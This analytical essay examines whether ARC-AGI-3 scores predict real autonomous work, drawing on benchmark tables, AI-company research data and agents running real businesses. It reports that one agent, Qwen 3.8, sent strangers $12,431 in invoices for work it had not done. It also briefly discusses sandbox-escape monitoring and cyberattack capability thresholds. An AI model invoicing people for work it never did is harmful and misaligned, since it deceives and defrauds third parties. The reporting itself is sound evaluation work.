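If ARC-AGI-3 measured something that limits autonomous work in general, that work should have improved markedly once the scores rose. The largest rise between two models from one company came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months after Sol. Here is how the two compare on other tests:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
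| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | learning unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ExploitBench | exploiting software flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | analysing programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | many benchmarks combined | 162 | 166 |

Every result improved, but by very different amounts. Astra failed about three-quarters less often than Sol on SRE-Bench, but only a fifth less often on OSWorld, although it took about half as long per task there. These are OpenAI's own figures, except for those in the first and last rows.

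The index comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest overall score, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Naam offers a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, Astra's modest four-point gain over Sol means it should manage tasks about 1.7 times as long, which is useful progress but far smaller than the change in its ARC-AGI-3 score.

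### Research inside the AI companies

OpenAI also tracks how its agents perform in its researchers' daily work. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The best ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% over the same period.

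Both improved, but the work did so unevenly. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still had trouble planning experiments and judging research, and that seemingly finished work could contain serious mistakes. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models got better. If they delegated harder tasks, the true improvement was larger than the rates suggest. The same report says that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind Astra.

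Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. An estimate based on Epoch's index and METR's tasks would put OpenAI's figure at almost nine hours, 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply over the same months.

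The 80% standard makes the agents look weaker than a 50% standard would. An agent can finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours and still fail more than a fifth of those that take half an hour. METR's task lengths are also based on how long people new to a project take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. But even a tenfold difference would not account for a factor of 33, and his comparison shows no sign of a sudden improvement in everyday research to match the one in the games.

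METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company's AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

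By Naam's account, METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's released models scored no more than 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 until July 2026. If AI help contributed to the faster pace from the start, then for months that help came from models that could barely play the games.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

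Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones, to METR's collection in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a broader update that METR published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

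Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because it works best where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and programming. ARC-AGI-3 also allows this, since a game confirms each success by moving on to the next level. But no program can reliably distinguish a useful evaluation from a useless one. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is therefore compatible with slow progress in research judgement, and one shouldn't expect scores on the games to predict research judgement.

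### Fifteen real businesses

Running a business requires several abilities that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. The agent has to choose among goals, work for days and deal with people who may ignore it. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Sol had 24 hours to expand an existing iPhone app. It made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue.

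The company repeated the experiment with seven models over 72 hours, giving each $300 and a computer. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue from any of them. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the company immediately voided the invoices. Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

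The newest test of this kind used models that had done very well on ARC-AGI-3. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The agents had no human help and could not send unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money during the test, which ran for 77 hours from their launch on 30 November.

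| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 0 | $89 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 11 | $203 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | not stated | not stated | 1 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all three models. Fable 5.2's 11 sales are arguably better evidence of ability than Astra's smaller loss.

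No people took part, so the test doesn't show that the models are worse at business than people. Most human founders would also struggle to turn a profit in just over three days with $1,000 and without being allowed to approach strangers. The test does show that a model can learn almost every ARC-AGI-3 game and still fail to make money quickly in a setting where customers give little feedback. There were too few sales to tell whether the models had improved since the summer. thezvi, who judged GPT-6.2 Astra by using it, thought it had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

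### What a correlation between benchmarks can show

A more systematic approach would be to correlate many models' ARC-AGI-3 scores with their results on other tests. The correlation would almost certainly be high, but it would be weaker evidence of a specific link than it seemed, because models have been getting better at nearly everything and any two scores that rise over time will correlate. ARC-AGI-3 scores would also correlate with the cost of agents at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily spending on them rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October.

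Learning more would require removing the effect of time, either by comparing models released in the same month or by checking whether a model that does unusually well on ARC-AGI-3 for its date also does so elsewhere. There are few such models, and the choice of harness can reverse their ranking. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but probably lost to it by two points with the Provider Adapter.

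From March to June, the Claude and GPT models that ARC Prize tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored between 0.18% and 1.5%. Scores this close to zero could hardly have revealed differences in the models' ability to do other work, however large those differences were. The Provider Adapter scores are now bunched just below 100%, which also makes differences hard to detect.

Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not how much better. A small increase in score might correspond to a large increase in ability, or the reverse. It is therefore reasonable to say that Astra was better than Sol at both games and computer use, but it makes little sense to say that its ability to learn games improved eight times as much.

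A strong correlation between ARC-AGI-3 and another benchmark with clear goals and automatic scoring would not show that either predicts autonomy outside the tests. The two could agree because they share those features, which much real work lacks. Naam's rule of thumb, which estimates time horizons from Epoch's index, worked well for the models in METR's sample but overestimated the length of real tasks at OpenAI by a factor of 33.

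### Capability figures and safety thresholds

AI companies have safety frameworks that require stricter precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI lists the ARC-AGI-3 result as a measure of capability, alongside scores in mathematics, science and office work. The model's safety level depends on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on these scores. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" in OpenAI's framework, which means it can find unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself.

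This division makes sense because a framework of this kind has to specify a harm and the ability that would make it possible, and a score on unfamiliar games identifies neither. A company that tied its precautions to ARC-AGI-3 would have treated Opus 4.6 as nearly harmless in March. It would also have had to choose between two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The recordings of the games may be more useful to safety researchers than the scores, because the software that records a model's moves can also record attempts to get around the rules. ARC Prize let Astra run its own code and reported no evidence that the model tried to break out of its isolated computer, though this is a single observation from one set of runs.

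### Use as an early warning

Supporters of ARC-AGI can point to one case in which it gave useful early warning. OpenAI's o3-preview did very well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and *ARC-AGI-3* claims that no other benchmark at the time precisely identified the arrival of this kind of reasoning. The practical effects took longer to appear. Founders told The Irish Times that the decisive moment for start-ups came in late 2025, with tools such as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released that November, 11 months after the o3 result.

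Tests for dangerous abilities cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and each takes time to build. A model that learned quickly in any setting could acquire abilities for which no test exists yet. It might also work out how an unfamiliar security system behaves, so its developers could no longer rely on its ignorance of that system. A general test of learning might reveal such fast learning before the specialised tests do. Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

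The record since then is less encouraging. ARC-AGI-3 scores were still near zero when METR's time horizons were already long and AI models were already breaking into live systems, so the later rise in scores came too late to warn of either. The rise also gave little notice of further advances, since Opus 5 reached 30% in July and by early September OpenAI had a model that was both far better at the games and "Critical" in cybersecurity. The o3 success is also a single case, described in hindsight by the people who run the benchmark, and the o3 that OpenAI released scored much lower.

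A system can also score well without being able to do autonomous work outside the tests. Practice on similar games or a better memory can raise its score, and Cognizant's small network did well on ARC-AGI-1 with no general ability.

These objections rule out treating a low score as reassurance, but they are weaker against treating a high score as a reason for further testing. If a general-purpose model suddenly does much better on hidden games, its developer has good reason to bring forward the slower tests of hacking, research and long unsupervised work. A false alarm would waste some testing time. The signal will be most useful just after a new format appears, before developers have had a chance to train for it.
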